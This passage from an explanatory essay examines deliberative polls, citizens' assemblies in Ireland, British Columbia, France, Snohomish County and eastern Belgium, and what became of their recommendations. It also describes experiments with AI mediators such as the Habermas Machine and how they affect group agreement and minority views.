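The follow-up came during a bitter presidential campaign. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) scored people from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) by combining their answers on the 26 proposals that most divided the parties.

| Policy area | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
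|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The largest shifts mostly faded. On immigration, participants kept less than a third of the movement they had made in Dallas, and on the economy about an eighth. The shift on health care appeared to last, but the control group's opinions had also moved over those ten months. After comparing the two groups, the researchers concluded that the long-term effects on policy opinions appear to "wash out". Warmer feelings towards the other party had faded too. The researchers did not repeat the policy questions after July 2020, so nobody knows whether participants' opinions changed again before the election.

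Participants and controls differed much more in how they said they would vote. In October 2020, 59.5 per cent of participants said they would vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 per cent of controls. Participants were also more likely to follow the campaign closely, to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Their knowledge of party control had not increased by the end of the weekend but had by the following July, which suggests that they were learning on their own. Fishkin and colleagues call the combination a "civic awakening".

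Biden's share of the vote was about 15 points higher among participants than among controls, a difference that is hard to explain. The researchers estimate that participation raised support for Biden by only about two points through its effect on policy opinions, or six points among people who started near the middle of the scale. Political knowledge, confidence and following the campaign helped explain whether people intended to vote at all, but had no significant effect on whether they intended to choose Biden. These estimates assume that no unmeasured trait influenced both the supposed cause and the vote.

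Dropout does not seem to explain the gap. In October, 463 of the 523 participants and 710 of the 844 controls answered the question about voting, and *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that differences between the two groups in party, age, education and other characteristics stayed stable across surveys. The groups also began with similar views of their opponents and differed on only two of seven general political knowledge questions. But participants had agreed to travel to Dallas and argue with strangers for several days, while controls only had to fill in questionnaires. People willing to make the trip might have responded differently to the campaign even if they had stayed at home. Matching the groups on measured characteristics makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

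The claim about turnout is weaker than the headline results suggest. Among people near the middle of the policy scale, where the researchers expected the greatest effect, participants were 6.4 percentage points more likely than controls to say they would vote, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### A moderator that does not draft the answer

Flying hundreds of people to Dallas is expensive, so researchers at Stanford built an automated moderator for video discussions. It puts about ten people in a group, runs a speaking queue and gives each speaker up to 45 seconds. It prompts quiet members, steps in when somebody is abusive and asks the group to vote on whether it has covered the arguments for and against a proposal. It also helps the group choose two questions for the experts. Unlike an AI mediator, it does not try to write a statement that everyone in the group will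 accept. Participants finish by answering the questionnaire individually.

A 2021 follow-up to America in One Room tested this moderator on climate and energy policy. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports that 962 people took part in 104 small groups, and another 661 served as controls. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. On 22 of the 27 most polarised questions, opinions changed significantly compared with the controls. Democrats also became more willing to include new nuclear power stations in the energy supply. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as others had rated human moderators.

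Such one-sided movement could mean that participants learned something, since most of it brought Republicans closer to accepting the scientific evidence on warming. But a slanted briefing would also have moved people in one direction. The organisers supplied arguments on both sides of each proposal and balanced the expert panels. These steps protect against bias better than anything in the moderating software, which can divide speaking time fairly even when the group is discussing a badly chosen list of options.

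A year later, before the 2022 congressional elections, the researchers asked people how important climate change was to their vote. Participants who rated it as more important were more likely to want a Democratic Congress, but there was hardly any such link among controls. Participants who considered climate change unimportant to their vote were 23 per cent less likely to support Democratic control than controls who said the same. On crime, which the groups had not discussed, participants and controls were similar.

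The researchers conclude that deliberation led people to vote more in line with their views on the issue. That is plausible, but people gave these ratings a year after the event. Somebody who still considers climate change unimportant after a weekend discussing it may differ in many ways from somebody who has never thought much about it, so the control group no longer fully rules out other explanations. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* also does not report whether the changes of opinion on the 72 policy questions lasted, so America in One Room is the better guide to how long such changes last.

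### Whether discussion changes who agrees with whom

Average opinions can hide a good deal of individual change. Suppose four Welsh residents rate the split limit 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 before a discussion, and the ratings afterwards are 4, 5, 5 and 6. The average is still 5. Everyone may have moved towards the middle and kept their place in the order, or the person who said 2 may now say 6 and the person who said 8 may now say 4. The council would see the same four numbers in either case, but in the second, one resident has become a supporter of the split limit and another has become a critic.

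Goyal and colleagues looked for this kind of reshuffling in two polls that used the automated moderator. The 2022 poll, on bullying and safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants in four countries. Both had large control groups, and Meta helped run both.

The researchers compared every pair of participants on every question and checked whether the one who gave the higher rating before the discussion still did so afterwards. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed it, so 1 means nobody changed places. The median across questions was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls in 2022, and 0.327 and 0.385 in 2023. The order changed more among participants than among controls on 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 93 per cent in 2023.

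Those percentages show that the effect was consistent, but they don't measure its size. Among the controls, who had discussed nothing, a tau of 0.296 means that about 35 per cent of pairs changed order. Among participants, about 38 per cent did. Discussion therefore reversed roughly two or three extra pairs in every hundred. Goyal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people reconsidered their views. It could also mean that some participants understood the questions differently by the end, or answered the second survey less carefully after several hours online.

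Discussion did not consistently bring participants' opinions closer together. In 2022, their opinions became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions, while the control group's did so on only two. In 2023, participants' opinions became more spread out on four of 44 questions. A process that rewards agreement might have hidden this increase in disagreement.

Reshuffling could help people on the losing side, because a former opponent may become an ally. But this measure covers only one question at a time. Residents of a street who oppose both the speed limit and the new car park could still lose every vote, even if their neighbours switched sides on each issue. To find out whether discussion makes permanent losers less common, researchers would have to follow the same people across several decisions.

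Goyal and colleagues also examined the discussions in an earlier poll of 617 people at American colleges and universities. A language model labelled 6,232 statements as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral. Groups that voiced more support moved further in favour of the proposal. Each step up this three-step scale was associated with a further shift of 1.6 points on a ten-point opinion scale. Even people who had said nothing about the proposal moved in the same direction. The link between voiced support and opinion change was stronger where speakers backed up their points, but not where they introduced new ideas.

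This poll had no control group, and people may voice support because they have already changed their minds. The measure of justification is also broad, since it counts examples and anecdotes. But if the link is causal, a campaign group could manipulate opinions by placing a few speakers with vivid stories in each discussion, even if nobody had to sign a statement.

### Could people revise what they had concluded?

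Most of the opinion changes faded within ten months, so participants were plainly able to abandon the opinions they held when they left Dallas. But people can return to an old opinion without correcting a mistake. Ratings alone cannot show why a change faded or lasted. Some people may have come across new evidence, while others may have gone back to friends and news channels that repeated only one side.

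Fishkin and colleagues compared people's votes with the policy scores they had given before the weekend, just after it and ten months later. In all three cases, the link between policy views and votes was stronger among participants than among controls, and the difference was greatest for the latest scores. Participants apparently voted on the opinions they held by then rather than the conclusions they had reached in Dallas. However, the three estimates are fairly close, and they don't show whether the later opinions were better.

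Fishkin and colleagues do not think the fading undermines a deliberative poll as a way of advising governments. They see its purpose as finding out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and a government can treat that as a recommendation even if participants later forget their reasons. This is a reasonable defence of a single consultation, but it is less reassuring for a council that has to keep a policy in place. If residents supported the split limit on Sunday and had lost interest by the following summer, opponents could easily win a vote to repeal it, whether or not it was working. In the earlier calculation, that would raise the chance of overturning a good limit as well as a bad one.

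A deliberative poll leaves a better record of disagreement than a set of signatures. At the end of the Australian weekend, 209 people put an appointed president first, but 67 still preferred direct election and 51 the Queen. They did not have to agree on a common text. The automated moderator also produces transcripts, so a council could look up what the drivers predicted about the road signs.

In its follow-up a year after the weekend, the Welsh council could also ask participants and controls for the strongest argument against their own view, then show some people in each group sound collision figures and others misleading ones. If participants responded more than controls to the sound figures and less to the misleading ones, the weekend would have made them easier to correct without making them easier to manipulate.

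## Citizens' assemblies: what became of their recommendations

Ten months after America in One Room, the voters who had met in Dallas had lost most of their new opinions, and they hadn't been asked to produce anything more lasting. Members of a citizens' assembly make recommendations, which a government can turn into law or put to a referendum. The later history of a recommendation shows whether people who took no part in the discussion accepted it and how hard it was to undo.

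Such cases cannot show how often assemblies succeed. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 deliberative assemblies worldwide, but most of the debate is about a few famous ones. Governments also choose the questions, often because they already lean towards change or want someone else to handle a risky subject. And we cannot observe how Ireland's abortion debate would have gone without an assembly.

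### Ireland moves abortion out of its constitution

In 1983 Irish voters chose, by 66.9 per cent to 33.1, to add a near-total ban on abortion to their constitution. The clause, known as the Eighth Amendment, recognised "the right to life of the unborn" alongside the mother's equal right (Carolan 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). Only a referendum can change the Irish constitution, so parliament could not relax the ban on its own. Voters later added clauses on the rights to travel and to information, but the ban stayed.

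In 2016 parliament referred the question to a citizens' assembly. Laffoy (2017) recalled in *Closing Speech by Chairperson, Ms. Justice Mary Laffoy* that members spent five weekends on it and heard from 25 medical, legal and ethical experts, as well as campaigners and women who described their own experiences. In April 2017 they voted in a fixed sequence, starting with whether to keep the clause in full (Citizens' Assembly, *Ballot 1*). A majority for keeping it would have ended the process.

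The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports that members voted 79 to 12 against keeping the clause in full. They were much more divided about what should happen to it. They voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend it instead of deleting it, and then 51 to 38 for a replacement that would let the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, legislate on abortion, rather than one that would set out the rules in the constitution itself.

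The second ballot caused a row. Some members said they had voted against deletion because Laffoy, a judge, had advised that deletion might leave the law uncertain, and one was no longer sure the advice was right. Laffoy repeated the advice, citing a barrister's paper, and refused to run the ballot again. If six of the 50 who voted against deletion had switched, deletion would have won. The result may have depended on how members understood a technical point of law, on which most had to trust Laffoy as chair.

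The next day they voted on which grounds should make an abortion legal. Support ranged from 93 per cent where a woman's life was at physical risk (newDemocracy, *Citizens’ Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared*, 2017) to 64 per cent for abortion with no restriction as to reasons (Irish Legal News, *Citizens’ Assembly backs liberalisation of abortion law*).

A parliamentary committee considered the report and preferred to delete the clause outright. The government instead proposed a single sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion, which was close to what the assembly had chosen in its third ballot. On 25 May 2018 voters accepted this by 66.4 per cent to 33.6. Parliament then passed an act that allows abortion for any reason in the first twelve weeks, after a three-day wait, and later only on limited medical grounds. The act left out one ground the assembly had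 approved, a serious foetal abnormality that is unlikely to be fatal.

Majorities of almost the same size voted in opposite directions in 1983 and 2018. A two-thirds majority evidently does not guarantee that a decision will last, but the constitution kept the 1983 decision in force for 35 years. At the time of the 2018 vote, nobody younger than 52 had been old enough to vote in 1983.

The assembly's narrow 51–38 vote in favour of putting the detailed rules in ordinary law mattered more for legal reversibility than its 79–12 vote, because a simple majority in parliament can change ordinary law. A future majority could correct a mistake, or restrict abortion again, without a referendum. For this reason, some people on either side of such a dispute prefer to have their position in the constitution.

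The act also required the health minister to review its operation within three years. The barrister Marie O'Shea led the review and in 2023 recommended, among other things, ending the compulsory three-day wait. The government therefore had to look for problems even if nobody was campaigning about them, though parliament did not have to act on the findings.

Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) presents the assembly as evidence that deliberation can help with deeply contested issues. The assembly may well have helped, but public opinion had already moved. In an Irish Times poll published the month before the assembly voted, only 16 per cent of the public wanted to keep the clause as it was, compared with 13 per cent of the members who voted. The assembly probably did more to show politicians what voters might accept than to create a majority for change.

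### The Irish referendums that failed

Another Irish assembly, on gender equality, reported in 2021. It recommended changing, among other things, a passage in the 1937 constitution about the importance of a woman's "life within the home". In March 2024 the government put two amendments to the voters, who rejected both.

| Subject | What the assembly recommended | What voters were offered | Voted against |
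|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Protect family life, including in families not based on marriage | A family may rest on marriage "or on other durable relationships" | 67.7% |
| Care | The state takes "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community | The state "shall strive to support" care that family members give one another | 73.9% |

The family amendment kept the assembly's aim but added the word "durable" to describe relationships, which opponents attacked as unclear because nobody could be sure which relationships the courts would count. The care amendment departed further from the assembly's advice. It required the state only to strive to support care, rather than to take measures to support it, and it left out care outside the family. In 2022 a parliamentary committee had suggested wording much closer to the assembly's. Free Legal Advice Centres, a rights organisation,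 wanted the 1937 passage removed but opposed the care amendment because it considered the new wording too weak.

The public never voted on the assembly's version, so the failure is poor evidence that they rejected what its members had agreed on. That does not mean voters would have accepted it. A firmer duty would have cost more and might have alarmed other people, and turnout was only 44 per cent. The imaginary Welsh council could make a similar change by replacing "punctual buses" with "efforts towards punctual buses" in a statement that sixteen residents had endorsed, while still citing their signatures.

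### British Columbia: near-unanimity and two defeats

An assembly in the Canadian province of British Columbia came far closer to unanimity than the Irish one but did not change the law. In 2004 its 160 citizens spent eleven months studying how the province elects its legislature. Under the existing system, first past the post, the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the seat. In the 2001 election, opposition parties won 42 per cent of the vote but only two of the 79 seats.

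Members of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform built detailed models of two alternatives to the existing voting system. Under the single transferable vote, people rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives, and votes that a candidate does not need pass to the voter's next choice. A mixed-member system combines local seats with others that bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of the vote. The assembly's report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), records that members preferred the single transferable vote by 123 to 31. The next day they rejected the existing system by 142 to 11 and recommended the single transferable vote by 146 to 7.

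Only seven members voted against the final recommendation, so most of the 31 who had wanted the mixed-member system must have backed it. It was their second choice, and they presumably thought it better than no change. The 95 per cent figure therefore measured how many members were willing to support the proposal and overstated how many thought it the best one. The two-stage vote reveals this difference, which a single vote on the final text would have hidden.

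The provincial government held a referendum in May 2005. To pass, the proposal needed support from at least 60 per cent of voters across the province and a majority in at least 60 per cent of districts. Elections BC's *Statement of Votes* (2010) shows that 77 of 79 districts voted yes, far more than the 48 required. But the province-wide yes vote was 57.69 per cent, so first past the post remained in place.

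The government acknowledged the strength of support and said voters had lacked important information, a map of the new districts. It arranged a second referendum for 2009 with the same thresholds. This time the single transferable vote won 39.09 per cent and a majority in only eight of 85 districts.

Several things had changed between the two votes. Voters now had the map, and the government had given half a million dollars to each of the campaigns for and against the new system. The 2005 ballot paper had asked whether to adopt the system "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly", while the 2009 one asked people to choose between the new system and the existing one, which it labelled as such. The assembly had also finished its work more than four years earlier. Fred Cutler and fellow political scientists surveyed voters during the 2005 campaign and found that those who knew about the assembly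 were more likely to support its proposal, partly because they trusted a body of ordinary people. If that trust won many votes in 2005, it may have faded as people forgot about the assembly. Nobody can separate any such effect from those of the map, the money and the question.

Some people blame the 60 per cent threshold. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee called it arbitrary, pointing out that Britain needed only half its voters to leave the European Union, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. A higher threshold may be justified when a vote changes the rules of later votes, because a temporary majority could otherwise rewrite those rules in its own favour. But only the new system had to meet the threshold, so if first past the post was a mistake, the threshold made it harder to correct.

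The assembly had wanted its proposal to be reversible, so it recommended that the province review the new system after three elections and involve citizens in the review. Voters in 2005 could therefore have tried the single transferable vote with a promised date for reconsidering it, but the ballot question did not mention the review.

In 2018 the province held a third referendum, without a new assembly, and 61.3 per cent voted to keep first past the post. In its November 2025 report, *Toward a Stronger Democracy in BC*, the legislature's Special Committee on Democratic and Electoral Reform asked the government to consider another assembly on the voting system. The premier, David Eby, was unwilling to put the question to voters again, and the government did not take up the idea. Supporters of change still have legal ways to reopen the question, but their political prospects are poor after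 three defeats.

### What France did with 149 proposals

The assemblies in Ireland and British Columbia each put one main recommendation to the voters. The French climate convention of 2019–20 produced 149 proposals, most of which needed a decision from the government or parliament. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to find socially fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" for a referendum, a parliamentary vote or direct regulation.

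Most proposals passed the convention by very large majorities. An exception was the proposal to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, which about 60 per cent supported. Macron accepted 146 proposals and refused three: the speed limit, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Parliament and the government then altered many of the others.

| Proposal | What became of it |
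|---|---|
| End domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours | Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, which at first affected three routes |
| Make serious damage to ecosystems ("ecocide") a crime | Parliament created a lesser offence |
| Tax cars that weigh more than 1,400kg | The tax began at 1,800kg, and parliament later lowered the figure to 1,600kg |
| Add climate protection to Article 1 of the constitution, by referendum | The two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording, so no referendum took place |

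Whether this was a success depends on what counts as adopting a proposal. The government could say it had acted on the flights, but the members could reply that most of the flights they wanted to stop were still operating. When the members met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

The convention's members could cite their large majorities in protest, but those majorities did not bind parliament. Legislators answered to different people and had not sat through the briefings. The weakened measures were in ordinary law, so later parliaments could strengthen or repeal them. The car tax moved partway back towards the convention's proposal.

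### Snohomish County and the 80 per cent rule

Organisers decide how much agreement a recommendation needs. The Irish assembly used simple majorities. In spring 2026, a citizens' assembly of residents in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, spent three weekends discussing how their county government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the 29 members voted anonymously on their phones and that each recommendation needed 80 per cent support.

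Of more than 50 proposals, 35 passed, according to Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*. The members agreed, for instance, that staff should disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails and that humans should always make final decisions. One of the proposals that failed was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job. It won 79 per cent. If all 29 members voted, that means 23 to 6, one vote short. (New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number of members as 40, which was the planned size, but no split among 40 voters rounds to 79 per cent.)

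Applying the same bar to the earlier assemblies shows how much depends on it.

| Vote | For and against | Share | Passes at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland: do not keep the abortion clause in full | 79–12 | 87% | Yes |
| Ireland: replace or amend it, do not delete it | 50–39 | 56% | No |
| Ireland: let parliament make the rules | 51–38 | 57% | No |
| British Columbia: single transferable vote over mixed-member system | 123–31 | 79.9% | No, by one vote |
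| British Columbia: recommend the single transferable vote | 146–7 | 95% | Yes |

Under an 80 per cent rule, the Irish assembly would have told parliament that the abortion ban should not stay as it was, but not what to do instead. Its 64 per cent vote for abortion without restriction as to reasons would also have failed. If members had needed 80 per cent, they might have discussed the options differently and found a compromise, or they might have settled for a vaguer recommendation.

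The rule also changes who can manipulate the result. With 29 voters and a simple majority, it takes 15 people to pass a slanted recommendation or to block a good one. With an 80 per cent rule, it takes 24 to pass a recommendation and only six to block it. A high threshold is therefore a good defence against proposals that serve a faction, but it lets a small group preserve whatever the county already does. In Snohomish, existing practice included several AI tools that members were surprised to find in use, including one that suggests questions for emergency call operators to ask.

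The organisers reduced this problem by listing in the final report the proposals that won between 50 and 80 per cent, under the label "broad support", so councillors can see that most members opposed replacing whole departments with AI. But such labels are easily misapplied. The summary of *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) applies "broad support" to the 35 proposals that passed.

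In the Welsh town, sixteen signatures out of twenty would have only just met the Snohomish threshold. One more refusal would have moved the speed limit statement from the first list to the second, even though the residents' views would have barely differed.

### Recording dissent

An assembly can preserve disagreement in several ways, some more useful than others to someone who later has to find a mistake. The simplest is to publish the vote. Laffoy assured the Irish minority that their "votes and voices will be recorded", but the figures show only how many people objected, not what they expected to go wrong. Members had also answered a written exercise, which the assembly used to make further recommendations. TheJournal.ie's *Citizens' Assembly publishes additional recommendations on the Eighth Amendment* (2017) counts five. The chair described the exercise as a source of "consensus issues",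 so it served mainly to find more agreement.

A minority report lets dissenting members explain their reasons. In 2016 a citizens' jury in South Australia considered whether the state should store nuclear waste from other countries. Two thirds of the jurors opposed it under any circumstances, but the jury's report also included the reasons of those willing to pursue the idea further. Anyone who reopens the question can start from both sets of arguments.

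Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school and joined the Snohomish assembly "very against AI", wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres, but facilitators kept returning the group to the official question. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some negotiation the organisers attached them to the report as an appendix. KNKX and Sanford both report the dispute. Jillian Youngblood, whose organisation ran the assembly, told both that facilitators had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls.

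That is a reasonable defence, since a group can't discuss everything and still finish. But the appendix exists because a few members were determined enough to do unpaid work and argue for including it. Four people with jobs and children who had doubts about a speed limit might not do the same. An organiser who wants a usable record could ask everyone who votes against a recommendation to write one sentence predicting what will happen if the government adopts it.

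### Pressure to agree and the influence of organisers

The Irish assembly used secret ballots, which protect members when they vote and remove one of the usual reasons for conforming. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after hearing everyone else in the group give it, but did so far less when they could write their answer privately. However, a secret ballot comes after the discussion, so if some members have kept quiet for three weekends because everyone else seemed to agree, the others will vote without having heard their reasons.

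Requiring agreement can give an outnumbered group a hearing, contrary to what critics of consensus might expect. In 2012 the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker published an experiment in which 94 groups of five people had to choose a principle for distributing income. When women were outnumbered and the group decided by majority, they spoke much less than the men. When the decision had to be unanimous, the gap disappeared, presumably because the men could no longer win without the women. In groups where women were a large majority, majority rule helped them instead.

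These were groups of strangers in a laboratory, deciding one question in a short meeting. Assembly members spend months or weekends together and come to like one another, which may make disagreement either safer or more awkward. Hillary Moralez, a Snohomish member who called herself something of a Luddite, arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI altogether. By the third weekend she accepted that AI could help with services such as translation and thought that stopping everything was "completely not an option". She said the conversations had helped her understand how other people used the technology. We can't tell from this whether a better argument had persuaded her or she had concluded that her position could never reach 80 per cent. Surveying members privately about their first choice before and after the final session might distinguish the two.

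Critics more often object to the influence of organisers than to pressure from other members. After the Irish report appeared, the Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" and said it had "abandoned even the pretence of balance", according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. The campaign had lost, so it had an obvious motive to criticise the process. The public also backed change by two to one in the later referendum, which counts against the suggestion that organisers had manufactured an unrepresentative result. But whether a result matches public opinion does not establish whether the process was fair.

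Stronger evidence comes from how assemblies work. In British Columbia, two political scientists designed and taught the learning phase, and one of the visiting experts had written the main textbook. A mistake shared by a few experts could therefore have reached all 160 members, much as a mistake in one language model could reach every table that consulted it. The government had also limited members to considering how votes become seats, which excluded the number of seats and rules on party funding, although people raised other democratic concerns at the public hearings. None of this shows that anyone unfairly favoured the single transferable vote, and an amateur group would have struggled without teachers.

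In France, a committee of lawyers helped members turn their ideas into legal text. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the convention, described the outcome as "co-construction" between the citizens and the people who guided them. Keeping officials out of an assembly removes one source of influence, but it also deprives members of some of the facts. In Snohomish, the county's executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, and several members complained that they couldn't question the people whose work they were regulating.

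AI could further separate members from their conclusions. Chwalisz and colleagues warn against programs that generate a consensus from people's views without any encounter between those people. They also describe organisers feeding transcripts to a language model and presenting the summary to the group as "what you said". Practitioners compare this to putting plastic wrap between people and their own work. Chwalisz and colleagues also suggest having a program point out when an emerging agreement has failed to deal with a strong objection, which would help with the problem in Snohomish. They offer these ideas as design proposals and do not test them.

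### Who checks what happened afterwards

Most assemblies disband after they report. The Irish Citizens' Assembly website lists no assemblies in operation, and the members who debated abortion had no formal part in the review that O'Shea led. The French members had to reassemble to judge what had happened to their proposals, and could only publicise their conclusions.

Snohomish County falls between these arrangements. Before the assembly met, HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* said the council should state which proposals it would adopt and why. Jared Mead, a councillor who supported the project, told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt them all, but that filing them away would be a disappointment. One of the 35 proposals was a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. Assembly members wanted the board to classify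 AI systems by risk and arrange audits, because they expected problems they had not had time to consider. The county could create or abolish such a board by ordinary law.

Members also discussed a rule for when the board should act. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 per cent, while others preferred 5 per cent. Any such threshold turns a general promise to review a system into a test the system can fail. A council could apply the same kind of rule to a speed limit by naming a collision figure in advance.

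The German-speaking community in eastern Belgium, which has about 80,000 people, has gone furthest in making follow-up on recommendations routine. In 2019 its parliament voted unanimously to create a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, chosen by lot from people who have already taken part in an assembly. Members serve rotating 18-month terms, so no group stays in control for long. The council chooses topics and convenes separate assemblies to discuss them. Early topics included care for the elderly and sick, inclusive schools and affordable housing.

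After an assembly reports, its members discuss the recommendations in public with members of parliament and the responsible minister. The politicians must give reasons for any they reject. The citizens' council then monitors those they accept, and assembly members return for a later public session on what has become of them. Unlike in the other cases, the government does not have sole control over which questions citizens discuss, and it cannot quietly weaken a proposal without facing some of the people who wrote it.

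The politicians still make the decision, as they do with advisory exercises such as the Taiwanese online consultation vTaiwan. The council's powers cover only matters that the small community controls, so it has not had to manage anything as divisive as Ireland's abortion referendum. Council members have all taken part in an assembly, so they may be more sympathetic to its recommendations than a random group would be, and less inclined to ask whether it made a mistake. A later parliament could abolish the whole system by simple majority because it rests on an ordinary decree.

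## Experiments with AI mediators and AI conversation partners

Members of the French climate convention needed months and the help of a committee of lawyers to write their proposals, whereas an AI mediator can write a joint statement for a small group in seconds. Researchers have tested how such tools affect people's opinions, often by comparing groups that used AI with similar groups that did not. Nobody can make that comparison for a national assembly, so the experiments are better evidence in this respect. They are weaker evidence of whether changes in opinion last, because most participants spent an hour or less on the task and many researchers never followed up with them.

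### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues ran the founding experiment, which tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They recruited 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom and put most of them in groups of five. In about an hour, each group considered three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

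For each question, participants had five minutes to write their opinion in private. One language model combined the opinions into candidate statements (Tessler and colleagues give 32 as an example in their 2026 review), and a second predicted how much each participant would agree with each candidate. The program then held a simulated election, using the predicted rankings as ballots.

Suppose five residents of the Welsh town use the machine and it produces three candidate statements. Statement A backs 20mph throughout, C backs 30mph throughout, and B says only that the town wants safe crossings and punctual buses. The second model predicts that two residents would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. B then beats both A and C by three votes to two, although only one resident ranks it first. The Schulze method, which the review names as one way of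 counting the ballots, always picks a statement that beats every other one head to head (a Condorcet winner) if there is one, so it would pick B. A rule like this favours statements that most people can live with. Some of those are good compromises, but others, like B, leave the question of the speed limit open.

The counting rule also has to handle near-copies, because a language model that writes 32 statements will repeat itself. If ten of them were versions of A and only first choices counted, A's supporters would split their votes. The designers chose a rule under which adding a near-copy of one statement does not change the result for the others. In an earlier version of the system, from 2022, researchers tried different ways of weighing people's predicted approval, from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied participant. Organisers who use such a tool are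 therefore choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how much a minority matters.

After the simulated election, participants ranked several of the machine's statements themselves, and the same rule determined the winner. Each participant wrote a private critique of the winning statement, and the program used the critiques to write a new set of statements. Participants ranked those too, then chose between the winning first draft and the winning revision. They knew throughout that an algorithm was writing the statements.

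The designers had trained the first model on statements that earlier participants rated highly, and the second on how earlier participants ranked them. When they removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated election mattered most for endorsement. The system's success therefore depends more on predicting what people will accept than on writing well.

### A better draft than an amateur's

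Tessler and colleagues tested how hard the task is for people by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators had some training in writing group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time.

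The machine's statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the human-written ones, and people tended to rate longer statements more highly. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 readers found them clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. But these readers saw no difference in how fairly the two sets summarised the group's opinions, or in whether they included the minority's view. The machine's statements seem to have been better written than the amateurs' but not noticeably fairer.

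The comparison covered only first drafts, since the human mediators did not receive critiques, but critiques improved the machine's work. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To check whether this was just because they had put more effort into it by then, the researchers had 50 more groups write critiques and then compare statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the critiques. The groups preferred the statements that took their critiques into account.

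A human mediator who could revise, or a professional who could ask people what they meant, might have done better than 44 per cent. But the designers' case doesn't depend on the program outperforming people. They point out that their human mediators needed several minutes for each statement, and that a program could in principle read hundreds of opinions at once, although they tested it only on groups of up to five.

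### Why groups agreed more afterwards

Before and after the hour, participants said how far they agreed with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured how united each group was with a simple formula:

group agreement = | percentage who agree − percentage who disagree |

A group of five scores 20 if it divides three to two, 60 if it divides four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous. The average score rose by six to nine points in the three main sets of groups, and by about eight overall. Since one person joining the majority adds 40 points, an average rise of eight is equivalent to one person doing so in every fifth discussion.

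The proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in one of the three sets. A group counted as unanimous as long as everyone was on the same side of the question, however weakly. A resident who somewhat agrees with keeping 20mph and one who strongly agrees both count as agreeing, even if one of them would happily accept the split limit.

In another 75 groups, participants read and rated one another's opinions instead of the machine's statements. Their level of agreement did not change, so learning what others think is not enough to produce the effect. But these participants could not reply to one another, so the experiment does not show that the machine brings people together better than a conversation would. The effect also does not seem to require AI. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found similar convergence in the rounds where participants had preferred a human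 mediator's statement to the machine's.

Participants' reports about themselves are harder to interpret. In 60 per cent of cases they said their view had not changed, and in 30 per cent they said it had moved closer to the group's. In two thirds of cases they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. So in at least a quarter of cases, people said they had not changed their minds but preferred the machine's wording to their own. The machine may have put their view better than they could in five minutes, or its text may, like statement B, have been broad enough to cover everyone's view.

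### What happened to minority views

The researchers also placed every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", using a program that converts text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They could then calculate how much weight a statement gave to the minority.

The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average. The machine's first statements gave it a weight of 0.29, equal to its share, and the revised statements gave it 0.36. On a scale where the minority's average position is 0 and the majority's is 100, the first statement would fall at 71 and the revision at 64. The critiques evidently gave the minority a second chance to influence the text.

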